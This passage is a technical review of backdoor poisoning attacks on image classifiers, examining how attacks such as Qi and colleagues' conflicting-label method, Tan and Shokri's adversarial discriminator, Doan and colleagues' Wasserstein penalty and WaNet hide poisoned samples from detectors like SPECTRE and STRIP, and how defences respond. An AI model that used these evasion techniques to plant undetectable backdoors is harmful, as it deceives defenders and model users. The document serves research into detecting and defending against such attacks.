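Qi and colleagues started from two informal explanations for why poisoned samples stand apart, and they regard the two as complementary. One, from Tran and colleagues, is that the signal for the trigger is excessively strong.

The other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut. It can fit the poisoned samples with the rule "trigger means bird", whatever the pictures show. This rule has little to do with telling birds from planes, so training doesn't push the network to represent triggered images and real birds alike.

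If the gap between triggered and clean inputs comes from an over-strong signal, it should shrink when the trigger has less effect on the scores. But if the network learns the trigger as a shortcut with its own features, the two groups could stay apart even when that effect is modest. Qi and colleagues therefore wanted poisoned data that would weaken the signal and also force the network to use the rest of the picture.

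### Conflicting labels and uneven triggers

Their first change is to add triggered pictures from all classes, chosen at random, that keep their true labels. Suppose a typical plane, like the one in the introduction, scores 4 points higher for "plane" than for "bird". If every triggered plane carries the label "bird", a larger shift toward "bird" always fits the labels better. If half of the triggered planes keep the label "plane", a shift of 30 gets that half wrong, and a shift of 2 gets the other half wrong. A network that can't tell the two halves apart does best with a shift of 4, which makes both labels equally probable. To fit every label, it must use details of the individual pictures.

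In TaCT, the class of a picture determines whether the trigger changes its label, so the network can learn a rule for the combination. When labels are assigned at random, there is no such rule, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the network has to blend the trigger with the picture's other features. This doesn't strictly follow, because large networks can memorise individual pictures, and a memorised picture could in principle lie anywhere in the last hidden layer's feature space.

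The conflicting labels also weaken the attack, since a shift of 4 points turns only about half of all planes into birds. To compensate, the attacker makes the second change, which is to put weaker triggers on the training pictures and use the full trigger only at test time. If the full trigger shifts the scores by 7 points, "bird" ends up 3 points ahead for the plane in the example, which gives it a probability of 0.95.

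The training triggers also vary from image to image. Qi and colleagues expected this to scatter the poisoned samples, so they would not form one easily found cluster.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues built a blended version of the attack, which lays a faint picture over the whole image, and a patch version, which uses small marks. Each used 150 mislabelled samples, or 0.3% of the training set, to attack a small network, ResNet-20. The table compares them with ordinary blended and patch attacks, and its figures are averages over three runs.

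| Attack | Success, no defence | Silhouette | Removed, spectral signatures | Removed, SCAn | Removed, SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended, ordinary | 89.0% | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Blended, built to mix | 76.5% | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Patch, ordinary (BadNets) | 99.9% | 0.47 | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Patch, built to mix | 97.5% | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

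Both new attacks had silhouette scores well below those of the six earlier attacks, which ranged from 0.26 to 0.47. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned samples in each of those six, although the other detectors gave conflicting results on several of them. Activation clustering removed no samples from either new attack. Accuracy on clean pictures was 91.6% and 91.5% under the new attacks, compared with 92.0% for a network trained on clean data.

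The two patch attacks in the table use different triggers, which could explain the difference in their results. To check this, Qi and colleagues also ran the new patch attack without the correctly labelled samples. It succeeded every time, and SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison.

A removal rate of zero doesn't prove that the poisoned and clean samples coincide. SPECTRE deletes 225 pictures in this test, all from the class it ranks as most suspicious. Even deleting 225 pictures at random from the target class would remove six or seven of the 150 poisoned samples, so removing none in three runs suggests that SPECTRE usually picked the wrong class. The attack succeeded, but this shows only that the target class as a whole did not look unusual.

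The spectral signatures defence avoids this problem because it deletes the same number of samples from every class. It removed an average of 20 poisoned samples in the blended attack and 15 in the patch attack, two to three times as many as expected by chance. The poisoned samples still lay slightly towards the edge of their class.

### How much depends on the network

On VGG-16, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of the poison in the blended attack and 53.3% in the patch attack, while the stronger detectors, SPECTRE and SCAn, removed none. More than half of the poison on that network was therefore far from the class average. On MobileNet-V2, spectral signatures removed only about 3%. Representation length doesn't explain the difference, since MobileNet-V2 has the longest representation of the three networks and ResNet-20 the shortest.

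In a companion paper, *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) plotted the blended attack on two networks. They found much stronger separation on the standard ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, than on ResNet-20, which has 270,000. On ResNet-18, SPECTRE removed 90.2% of the poisoned samples in the blended attack and 77.8% in the patch attack, and retraining reduced the attacks' success rates to 3.9% and 1.1%, respectively.

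SPECTRE also deleted about five times as many pictures in that test as in the earlier one, so the two tests differ in more than the network. If all the deletions came from the target class, deleting the same number at random from that class would have removed about a fifth of the poison, far less than SPECTRE did. On a common network of ordinary size, a detector that knew nothing about the trigger could still find most of the samples designed to evade detection.

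On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all the poison in two ordinary attacks but none in the versions built to mix with the target class, which succeeded 60.8% and 85.7% of the time. On GTSRB it also removed none of the poison built to mix, but it did just as badly against three ordinary attacks, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of mixing.

### Taking the changes apart

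Qi and colleagues also ran the blended attack with each of the two changes alone. Together with the ordinary attack and the version with both changes, these runs cover all four combinations.

| Correctly labelled triggered samples | Weaker, varied training triggers | Success, no defence | Removed, SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| No | Yes | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
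| Yes | No | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The varied triggers alone leave the attack easy to detect. The correctly labelled samples hide the poison better but, used alone, lower attack success by 37 points. Adding the weaker, varied triggers to them recovers 24 of those points and reduces detection further.

This is better evidence for the role of conflicting labels than for either explanation of the gap. The conflicting labels both weaken the trigger's signal and spoil the shortcut, so their effect can't show which mattered more. The varied triggers can't show this either, because Qi and colleagues weakened and varied them at the same time.

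An attack from research on joint training gives independent support. It uses several separate pixels as triggers and combines them at test time. Adding correctly labelled triggered samples cut the share of poison that SPECTRE removed from 64.0% to 10.0%, and lowered the attack's success rate from 87.7% to 73.8%. The same varied patches did not protect TaCT, and SPECTRE removed 99.3% of its 150 poisoned samples. So random labelling seems to matter, not just the presence of triggered pictures with true labels.

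### Paying for concealment

Qi and colleagues next kept the 150 mislabelled samples of the blended attack fixed and varied the number of correctly labelled ones.

| Correctly labelled triggered samples | Success, no defence | Removed, SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
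| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Adding samples, up to 200, makes the backdoor less successful but better hidden. Beyond that, SPECTRE already removes no poison, so more samples only weaken the backdoor. In four of the ten settings tested, the trigger worked more often on the network retrained after SPECTRE than on the undefended one, by 4 to 8 points. SPECTRE had removed no poison in those cases, so the differences probably come from chance variation between training runs, and smaller differences elsewhere in the table may too.

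The number of mislabelled samples also matters. With 50, the blended attack succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 69.7% for an ordinary blended attack with 50 samples. SPECTRE removed 84.0% of the ordinary attack's poisoned samples, so using few samples is not enough to hide them. As the number of mislabelled samples approached 1,000, the defences began to catch far more of the poison, even though the number of correctly labelled samples had increased in proportion.

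Qi and colleagues explain that the network unavoidably learns a strong signal for a pattern it sees so often. The gap might instead stay the same and become easier to find, because the variance that a mean shift adds to a class depends on the poisoned share. Going from 150 to 1,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 clean ones multiplies that variance by about five, even if the shift doesn't change. Measuring the gap at each dose would distinguish these explanations, but Qi and colleagues report only removal rates at those doses.

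The attacker faces a similar trade-off when using the finished backdoor. STRIP screens inputs by overlaying clean pictures on each one and flagging it if the prediction hardly varies. When used to filter the training set, it caught 21.3% of the poison in the patch version, compared with all of it for BadNets. When used on test inputs, at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of clean pictures, it caught nearly all the triggered ones.

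Qi and colleagues then tried weaker triggers at test time. As the attack success rate fell from 97.5% to 86.5%, 59.7% and 25.6%, the share of triggered inputs that STRIP detected fell from 99.0% to 70.0%, 35.0% and 5.3%. The network's predictions evidently depend more on the trigger for test inputs with the full trigger than for poisoned training samples. The published latent-space plots and silhouette scores describe training samples, so the triggered inputs an attacker would use might lie farther from the target class.

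### The difference that remains

Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which samples were poisoned to fit a flat boundary between the poisoned and clean samples in the last hidden layer, then plotted each sample's distance from it. The two groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but they still differed. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether an attacker who only poisons data can make the groups indistinguishable. Earlier attacks in which the attacker controlled training had come closer to doing so.

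Part of the remaining difference could be an artefact of the fitting. If 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean samples came from the same distribution in 64 dimensions, their averages would still differ a little in every dimension by chance. Along the direction that best combines these differences, the averages would lie about 0.66 standard deviations apart. The published histograms don't come with a number to compare with this.

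The attack shows that, at least on some networks, a backdoor can work without leaving a cluster that standard detectors can find. Triggered and clean samples might still always differ somewhere in the last hidden layer.

### Choosing pictures near the class boundary

He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, left the trigger and the labels unchanged and changed how an attacker chooses which pictures to poison. Most attacks choose them at random. He, Xing and colleagues instead trained a network on clean data and chose pictures that it rated about as likely to be in the target class as in their true class, such as planes that look a little like birds.

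In their plots of BadNets and a blended attack on CIFAR-10, poison made from randomly chosen pictures formed a distinct cluster, while poison made from boundary pictures lay closer to the target class. They also found that the farther a picture was from the centre of its own class in a clean network, the closer its triggered version tended to lie to the target class in the backdoored network.

With 0.2% of the data poisoned and ResNet-18 as the network, the effects on success were as follows.

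| Attack | Pictures chosen | Success, no defence | Success after spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | At random | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| BadNets | Near the boundary | 93.6% | 20.2% |
| Blended | At random | 89.7% | 43.7% |
| Blended | Near the boundary | 86.5% | 55.7% |

The gain is modest. Spectral signatures still stopped most of the BadNets attack, and attack success after a defence only indirectly measures how far apart the groups are.

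To explain the trade-off, He and colleagues analysed a simple linear classifier with two classes, each spread evenly over a disc of radius $r$. They put the centre of the target class at zero and added a single poisoned point $\tilde{x}$. As the number of clean samples grows, the squared distance of that point from the target class, measured in the class's own standard deviations, approaches

$$\frac{4\|\tilde{x}\|^2}{r^2}.$$

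For a disc of radius 1, a poisoned point 3 units from the centre is 6 standard deviations out, and one at 1.5 units is 3 standard deviations out. Choosing a picture that already lies near the target class therefore makes the poisoned sample harder to spot. But in this model, the attack succeeds more often when the poisoned point lies closer to the centre of its own class. The model is only a rough guide to real attacks because it has one poisoned sample and two dimensions, and it takes the representation as given.

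Boundary pictures also bear on the old disagreement about what causes the gap. If the trigger overwrote everything else in a picture, the choice of picture should make little difference. There are two possible explanations for the result. Some features of the source class may survive, as Chen and colleagues thought, with fewer of them left when the plane looks like a bird. Or the trigger may not have to change the scores as much. If a plane scores only half a point higher for "plane" than for "bird", training can fit the false label with a much weaker trigger signal. He and colleagues' measurements are compatible with both explanations.

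### Forcing the groups apart during training

An attacker who poisons data has to commit to it before the defender does anything. Qi and colleagues call this the defender's home-field advantage and argue that most detection methods fail to use it. Defenders usually train a network in the ordinary way, as the attacker expected, and hope that a gap appears between poisoned and clean samples. They could instead train a network solely to make the two behave differently, and that network wouldn't have to be accurate.

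Their method, confusion training, also needs a small set of clean pictures, whose labels the defender doesn't have to know.

1. Train a network on the poisoned dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training on two kinds of batches. One comes from the poisoned dataset with its given labels. The other comes from the clean set, carries deliberately wrong random labels and gets much more weight.
3. Draw new wrong labels at every step, so that the network can't memorise them.
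4. Discard the training samples with the highest loss and repeat, so that poison makes up a growing share of what is left.
5. Flag the samples in suspicious classes whose given label the final network still predicts.

The wrong labels destroy the link between what a picture shows and its class, but not the link between the trigger and the target label, because no picture in the clean set has a trigger. The confused network therefore misclassifies most clean pictures but still gives most poisoned ones the target label.

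On ResNet-18, the method found 96.2% of the poisoned data in the blended attack and 96.0% in the patch attack, while wrongly flagging 3.5% and 2.8% of the clean data. After the network was retrained on the remaining data, the attacks succeeded 2.2% and 1.4% of the time. On GTSRB, the method found 98.3% and 94.2% of the poisoned data.

The conflicting labels did not protect the poison, perhaps because more than half of the triggered pictures still carry the target label. In the blended attack, 150 triggered pictures carry that label falsely, and another 150 are labelled correctly and spread over ten classes, about 15 in each. The target label therefore appears on about 165 of the 300 triggered pictures, and each other label on about 15. Once training has scrambled the rest of the picture, the trigger still predicts the target class.

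With 250 clean pictures instead of the usual 2,000, the method wrongly flagged 21.4% of the clean data in the blended attack and 17.2% in the patch attack, though retraining on the rest still gave over 91% accuracy. The method was also unstable on VGG-16 and the much deeper DenseNet-121. Qi and colleagues attribute this to these networks being harder to train.

In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found two more weaknesses in confusion training. It removed none of the poison in an attack that leaves all labels correct and tunes its trigger to resemble the target class's own features, presumably because scrambling the ordinary features scrambles such a trigger too. It also missed all 25,000 poisoned pictures when half of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, possibly because its settings suited lower poisoning rates.

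Pan and colleagues' own method alternates between lowering the loss on a small set of clean pictures and raising it on the suspect training set. The two steps roughly cancel for clean pictures in the training set, because they resemble those in the clean set. The first step does not offset the second for poisoned pictures, so their loss rises, which makes them detectable.

When poison is rare, the second step acts mostly on clean images and works poorly. The method therefore trains a small auxiliary network to pick out the training images least like the clean set, then applies the second step only to those. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it found between 90.7% and 100% of the poison, including 92.0% in the attack that defeated confusion training.

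These seven attacks do not include any built to mix poisoned data with the target class, so the result may not hold for those. The auxiliary network uses features from the ordinary backdoored network, which Qi and colleagues' attacks try to blend. Pan and colleagues say these features need to give only an imperfect signal, and the small difference that remains may or may not provide one.

They also give a general reason to expect that some detector can succeed. Triggered pictures do not occur in clean data, so the two distributions don't overlap. The lowest possible error in telling two distributions apart is half of one minus the distance between them, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 (Le Cam's bound). Without overlap, the distance is 1 and the error is 0. Mixing in one network's last hidden layer doesn't change this, because the mixing is a property of that network and not of the pictures.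 But the argument doesn't provide a way to find the detector, and it doesn't apply to a trigger that also occurs in clean pictures.

An attacker can adapt to this kind of defence too. Pan and colleagues tested their method against an attacker who knew every detail of it and adjusted the poisoned pictures accordingly. The share of BadNets poison the method found fell from 99.5% to 60.6%. An attacker who didn't know which networks the defender would use gained almost nothing with BadNets.

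### Looking elsewhere than the training clusters

Other defences don't rely on the clusters. SentiNet looks for a small region of a picture that dominates the network's decision. In the companion paper's tests on CIFAR-10, it found 94.4% of the poison in the patch version built to mix but only 1.4% in the blended version, which has no such region. A detector that examines the pictures' frequency content, without using the backdoored network, found 65.3% of the patch poison and 78.0% of the blended poison. That wasn't enough to stop the patch attack, which still succeeded 98.5% of the time after retraining.

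A defender can also search the trained network for a pattern that sends pictures to one class. Qi and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs such a pattern and then trains the network to ignore it. It cut the success rate of the patch version to 2.2% but left the blended version at 72.4%. The class-subspace detectors of Yang, Miller and Kesidis also search the trained network, but for inputs whose representations fit no known class. Neither search needs the poisoned training samples to form a cluster. Both depend on how the network responds to a full-strength trigger, which in these attacks is stronger than any trigger in the training data.

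## Attackers who control training: the two groups made to coincide

Qi and colleagues changed only the training data, and a small difference between poisoned and clean samples remained. An attacker who trains the network can also penalise that difference in the training objective. The threat is realistic when a customer downloads a finished model or pays someone else to train one, because the customer never sees the objective.

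### A classifier trained against a detector

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained a classifier together with a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator takes the penultimate-layer representation of an input and estimates whether the input carried the trigger. Let $H(x)$ be the representation, let $B(x)$ be 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for clean ones, and let $\mathcal{L}_D$ be the discriminator's loss. The discriminator learns to make $\mathcal{L}_D$ small, while the classifier learns to make

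$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big)$$

small. The first term is the usual classification loss, which includes the false labels of the poisoned samples. The minus sign rewards the classifier when the discriminator makes mistakes, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward.

As printed, the formula has the discriminator compare triggered inputs with clean ones from every class, so the classifier can't make the two groups indistinguishable. All triggered inputs must land in the region that the final layer labels "bird", but only about a tenth of clean CIFAR-10 pictures land there, so the discriminator can beat chance by flagging everything in that region. Its advantage is smallest when triggered inputs are spread over the bird region exactly as clean pictures of birds are.

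Tan and Shokri put a small patch on 5% of the training pictures and trained two kinds of network in the ordinary way. They then continued training these networks against the discriminator, and ran activation clustering and spectral signatures on both versions. The table gives the adjusted Rand index of the two k-means clusters, which is 1 if the clusters match the poisoned and clean groups perfectly and about 0 if they match no better than chance. It also gives the share of the poisoned pictures that spectral signatures failed to remove.

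| Network and dataset | Rand index, ordinary training | Rand index, against the discriminator | Poison left, ordinary training | Poison left, against the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 1.7% | 63.0% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.271 | 1.5% | 68.5% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 2.4% | 46.9% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.642 | 0.6% | 54.4% |

When either defence filtered the data using the ordinary network, the trigger worked at most 1.9% of the time on a network retrained on the remaining data. When the filtering used the network trained against the discriminator, the trigger worked between 74% and 97% of the time. Tan and Shokri report accuracy on clean pictures only in plots, so it is hard to judge how much the attack reduces it.

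The two versions of each network learned from the same poisoned pictures with the same labels, so the backdoor could work without the near-perfect clusters that appeared after ordinary training. The clusters dissolved much more in some cases than in others. Only VGG on CIFAR-10 had an index near zero, and it trained against the discriminator for 1,000 passes over the data, compared with 30 for the other three.

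The spectral results also show that a detector can fail even when the two groups do not coincide. The filter deleted 1.5 times as many pictures as were poisoned, about 46% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 69% on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, random deletion would have left about 54% of the poison, and the filter left 63% in one run and 47% in the other. On GTSRB, random deletion would have left 31%, and the filter left 69% and 54%. If the deletions followed the paper's description, the filter in the DenseNet run on GTSRB removed nearly every clean sign in the target class and kept most of the poisoned ones. The poisoned signs must then have scored systematically lower than the clean ones, perhaps because they sat near the middle of a more widely spread class. Deleting the lowest-scoring signs instead would have caught many of them.

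Tan and Shokri also tested a defence that removes the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered inputs. With ordinary training, this eliminated the backdoor from VGG on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of accuracy. When the network had been trained against the discriminator, eliminating the backdoor reduced accuracy to about 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. The trigger evidently shared neurons with clean images, as it did in Li, Pang and colleagues' contrastive networks. The attack needed all 1,000 training passes to evade this defence, but only 30 to evade the two filters.

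An attacker can defeat the neuron-removal defence without mixing the two groups. Tan and Shokri did so by shrinking the activations of the neurons that respond to the trigger. If a neuron's activations shrink to a hundredth of their size and the next layer multiplies them by a hundred, the output stays the same, but the difference between the groups' averages becomes a hundred times smaller. The groups are still as easy to tell apart, because the neuron's own variation shrinks by the same factor. A detector that whitens the representations first, as SPECTRE does, would undo the shrinking.

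The filtering tests are odd in that the defender has the poisoned training data but examines it through the attacker's network. Such a defender could train their own network on the data, and the ordinary networks in the table separated these poisoned pictures from clean ones almost perfectly. The attack therefore matters most to customers who receive a network without its training data and want to screen inputs as they arrive.

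### A penalty on the distance between two clouds

*Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) replaced the discriminator with a formula for the distance between the two groups. Its trigger is faint noise that a generator network computes separately for each picture. The generator learns to produce noise that makes the backdoored network assign pictures to the target class while keeping this distance small.

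The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another, using the pairing that requires the least movement. On a line, that means sorting both groups and pairing their points in order. Doan and colleagues use the version that takes the square root of the average squared move. Suppose three birds lie at 0, 1 and 2. If three triggered planes lie at 8, 9 and 10, every point moves 8 units and the distance is 8. If all three planes lie at 1, the moves are 1, 0 and 1, and the distance is 0.82, even though the two groups have the same mean. The measure therefore responds to differences in spread as well as in average position.

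In many dimensions the cheapest pairing is hard to compute. A common shortcut projects both clouds onto many random lines and averages the distances along them. Doan and colleagues use only as many lines as there are classes, and take their directions from the rows $w_c$ of the final layer's weights, scaled to a common length:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\mathcal{W}\big(w_c\cdot h,\; w_c\cdot h'\big)^2}.$$

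Here $h$ ranges over clean representations, $h'$ ranges over triggered ones, and $\mathcal{W}$ is the distance on a line. Apart from scaling and the bias terms, the penalty compares the two groups' score distributions for each class.

A gap that changes none of the scores therefore adds nothing to the penalty, and most directions in the last hidden layer don't affect the scores. In the three-dimensional example from the introduction, the measure would be zero for birds at (5, 1, 0) and triggered planes at (5, 1, 9), although they are 9 units apart. Doan and colleagues give a proof that their measure is zero only when the two groups are identical. It assumes that the projections never send different points to the same values, which a map from 512 numbers to ten cannot guarantee.

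A small penalty therefore doesn't show that the groups overlap, but Doan and colleagues also ran tests that don't rely on it. Without the penalty, triggered and clean pictures formed clearly separate groups in t-SNE plots, and with it they mixed. The adjusted Rand index for DenseNet was 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on GTSRB, and for VGG it was 0.0002 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on GTSRB, all lower than for Tan and Shokri's attack. Spectral scores for 5,000 clean and 500 triggered pictures also overlapped.

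The attack reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 94% of clean images correctly and gave the target label to 99% of triggered ones. Both figures were 99% on GTSRB, and on Tiny ImageNet they were 57% and 99%. Other attacks with hidden triggers, which were not designed to mix the two groups, came within one percentage point of the same accuracy. Doan and colleagues report lower success rates for Tan and Shokri's attack, 90% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on GTSRB.

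Under STRIP, the input screen that caught nearly all of Qi and colleagues' full-strength triggers, predictions varied about as much for Doan and colleagues' triggered pictures as for clean ones. Their generator makes the same kind of noise for training and testing, so the attacker doesn't need a stronger trigger at test time, which might give the input away.

The groups still didn't coincide exactly. On CIFAR-10, Doan and colleagues measured a Wasserstein distance of 0.084 between triggered and clean pictures, compared with 0.027 between two random subsets of clean pictures. On MNIST the distances were 0.045 and 0.010. Repeated measurements varied by at most 0.006, so chance does not explain the remaining gap. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures also use only the final layer's directions. If they do, the gap in the whole space could be larger.

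### A warped picture without a spectral signature

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, hid a backdoor from spectral signatures without any penalty on the representations. Their trigger slightly warps the whole picture. The attacker controls training and adds randomly warped pictures with their true labels, so the network has to learn the trigger's particular warp. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 94.2% of clean pictures and 93.6% of randomly warped ones, and gave the target label to 99.6% of triggered ones.

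In an appendix, Nguyen and Tran repeated one of Tran and colleagues' plots with 5,000 clean and 1,172 triggered pictures, and the two groups were "completely inseparable" along the principal direction. Nguyen and Tran's "one possible explanation" is that in older attacks a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger and produce the signature, and that WaNet has no such neurons. In support, they removed the neurons that clean pictures activate least, and found no point at which the attack failed while accuracy stayed high.

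It can't be the whole explanation, because the spectral method doesn't depend on how many neurons the shift is spread across. A shift of 10 units in one neuron has the same length as a shift of 0.44 in each of 512 neurons, and adds the same variance along its own direction.

As in the attacks that only SPECTRE caught, a large gap between the groups can be masked by wider natural variation. Triggered pictures made up 19% of Nguyen and Tran's sample, so the shift could reach about 2.5 times the class's standard deviation along its widest direction without becoming the principal direction. If the standard deviation of clean pictures is ten times smaller along the shift than along the widest direction, the groups could be 25 standard deviations apart, measured along the shift, without the gap appearing in the plot.

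Other measurements suggest that WaNet leaves a gap of this kind. Doan and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of networks with the WaNet backdoor and described the triggered pictures as "completely separated" from clean pictures with the same predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein distance between the two was 0.253, nine times the distance between two clean subsets. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) gives WaNet an adjusted Rand index of 0.99 on CIFAR-10, higher than the 0.74 for BadNets. (The attack the paper proposes scored 0.48 and succeeded every time.) Both teams trained their own networks, so the representations may differ from those in Nguyen and Tran's plot. But a test of a warping attack by Huang, Li and colleagues is also consistent with a gap, since spectral signatures picked out far fewer poisoned samples than random choice would have.

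### What the labels require

A triggered picture of a plane can't have the same representation as the clean picture, because the network labels them differently. The plane in the earlier examples scores 4 points higher for "plane" than for "bird", so the trigger has to move its representation by more than $4/\|w_{\text{bird}} - w_{\text{plane}}\|$.

A backdoored network doesn't have to separate a triggered plane from a real bird in its last hidden layer, because the attacker wants both labeled "bird". If the triggered plane has exactly the same activations there as some bird, the final layer still gives the label the attacker wants.

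A backdoor can in principle work without separating triggered inputs from the target class in the last hidden layer. Suppose the target class is birds. Take a classifier trained on clean data and add a component in front of it that looks for the trigger. The component passes on any picture without the trigger, and replaces any picture that has it with one of many stored photographs of birds, chosen by some irrelevant detail of the original picture. Every triggered input then has the last-layer activations of a real bird photograph. If the choice of photograph is effectively random, triggered inputs also have the same distribution as birds, and no test on that layer can tell the two apart.

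The component must choose among many photographs to keep triggered inputs hidden. If it always substituted the same one, the network would still produce the intended label, but all triggered inputs would share one point, and a search for dense regions would find them. Matching the whole distribution is a much stricter requirement than matching the label, and only the attacker needs to meet it.

The argument also covers only the last hidden layer. Triggered and clean images still differ, and the component that detects the trigger must treat them differently somewhere earlier in the network. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) argues that attacks such as Doan and colleagues', which pull the representations together, make triggered inputs less typical of ordinary data, and so may not reduce the overall distance between the backdoor and the network's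 legitimate task.

The experiments come close to the imagined network but do not reach it. Tan and Shokri's discriminator is a demanding test because it learns from labeled examples and can draw curved boundaries. They report that its loss settled at a constant value. However, a discriminator trained while the classifier was still changing may be weaker than a new one trained on the finished network. Neither they nor Doan and colleagues report training a new discriminator in this way, or fitting a linear boundary to some samples and testing it on others.

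### Whether ordinary training would get there

If the scores are the same, the training loss is the same whether triggered and clean inputs are separate or merged, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. The two groups formed separate clusters in all four cases in Tan and Shokri's ordinary networks, and also in Doan and colleagues' networks without the penalty.

Part of Doan and colleagues' procedure resembles ordinary training, though. On CIFAR-10, they trained the generator and the classifier alternately for 50 passes, then froze the generator and trained only the classifier for another 450. The penalty applies only to the generator, so during those 450 passes the classifier minimised the usual loss on clean and triggered pictures, yet the groups still overlapped at the end. This suggests that ordinary training need not separate the groups once they have merged, at least with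 triggers tuned for the purpose. It doesn't show whether a network with random starting weights would merge them. Testing that would require saving the triggered pictures, as an attacker who can only poison data would, and training a new network on them.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. Their defence adds a small branch to the network during training. The branch tends to learn the trigger first, and the defender removes the branch afterwards. To challenge the defence, they acted as an attacker and tuned the noise on each poisoned CIFAR-10 picture to make its features resemble clean ones. The network they trained along with the noise reached 75.6% accuracy and an attack success rate of 80.8%. The same architecture reached 91.2% accuracy on clean data.

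When Zhu and colleagues trained a network with their defence on the tuned pictures, the success rate fell to 1.9% and accuracy rose to 90.0%. They conclude that such hiding is difficult to transfer to a model trained without the attacker's loss. The success rates of two other attacks that they tuned against the defence also fell, from above 99% to at most 0.01%.

The tuned network's low accuracy and success rate don't measure how much of either an attacker must give up to hide triggered pictures among the target class. As printed, the attacker's objective compares each triggered picture with the clean version of the same picture. These must differ for the trigger to change the label, so the objective works against the backdoor. To hide poisoned planes, an attacker would have to make them resemble birds. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the noise for only ten passes, which may account for some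 of the lost accuracy.

The evidence on transfer is indirect too. Zhu and colleagues report how often the trigger worked after their defence, but not where the poisoned pictures lay in a new network. Their defence traps easily learned triggers, so it would have stopped the attack if the hiding had failed to transfer, but it might also have stopped the attack if some of the hiding had survived. Training an undefended network on the same pictures and measuring its last hidden layer would distinguish these cases. The tuned attack did leave slightly more of the backdoor in the main network than the other two attacks, so the tuning may have had some effect.

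Zhu and colleagues' plots also suggest that ordinary training doesn't always keep the groups apart. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with BadNets poison, they describe the poisoned and clean pictures as "highly entangled". In a network pretrained on ImageNet, the poisoned pictures formed a fairly isolated group. The entangled result conflicts with the near-perfect clusters in Tan and Shokri's ordinary networks, and with Qi and colleagues' finding that BadNets had the highest silhouette score of the attacks they compared. A t-SNE plot without a score is weak evidence against either finding. The difference between the plots does suggest that the starting weights matter, perhaps because a pretrained network already groups ordinary birds and planes before it is trained on the trigger.

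## Attacks without a single target class

Qi et al. and Doan et al. designed their attacks to close the gap between triggered and clean inputs. The gap seems to narrow in some other settings even though nobody tried to hide it, and most of these lack a single target class.

An all-to-all attack moves each class to a different label, usually the next one in the list, as when Chen and colleagues labelled triggered 3s as "4". An untargeted attack gives each triggered picture a random label, because the attacker only wants wrong answers. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests both kinds and argues that defences based on the last hidden layer fail against them.

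### Why a fixed shift can't work

With one target label, a trigger can work by adding the same vector to every picture's representation, provided the vector raises the target's score enough. A short calculation shows that this is impossible in an all-to-all attack. Suppose the trigger adds a vector $v$, which adds a fixed amount $t_i = w_i \cdot v$ to the score of class $i$. Let $m_i$ be the margin by which an untriggered picture of class $i$ scores higher for its own class than for the next one. This margin is positive if the network classifies the picture correctly. The trigger moves the picture to the next class only if

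$$t_{i+1} - t_i > m_i .$$

If we add up these conditions for all the classes, with the last class moving to the first, each $t$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the left side is zero. The right side is a sum of positive numbers, so the conditions can't all hold.

The trigger therefore has to shift different classes in different directions, and the network has to combine the trigger with the picture's content before the last hidden layer. A neuron that responds only to the trigger can't determine the label by itself, so strengthening it does less to reduce the training loss. Hou and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. During the first ten passes over CIFAR-10, the success rate of attacks with one target label rose quickly to nearly 100%, while that of the all-to-all and untargeted versions stayed below the accuracy on clean pictures. When the trigger was a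 small patch, the part of the picture that most affected the prediction was a small area around the patch for attacks with one target label, but lay mostly elsewhere for the other two kinds.

The calculation doesn't rule out a separation between triggered and clean pictures, because the network could shift every triggered picture along a direction that affects no class score.

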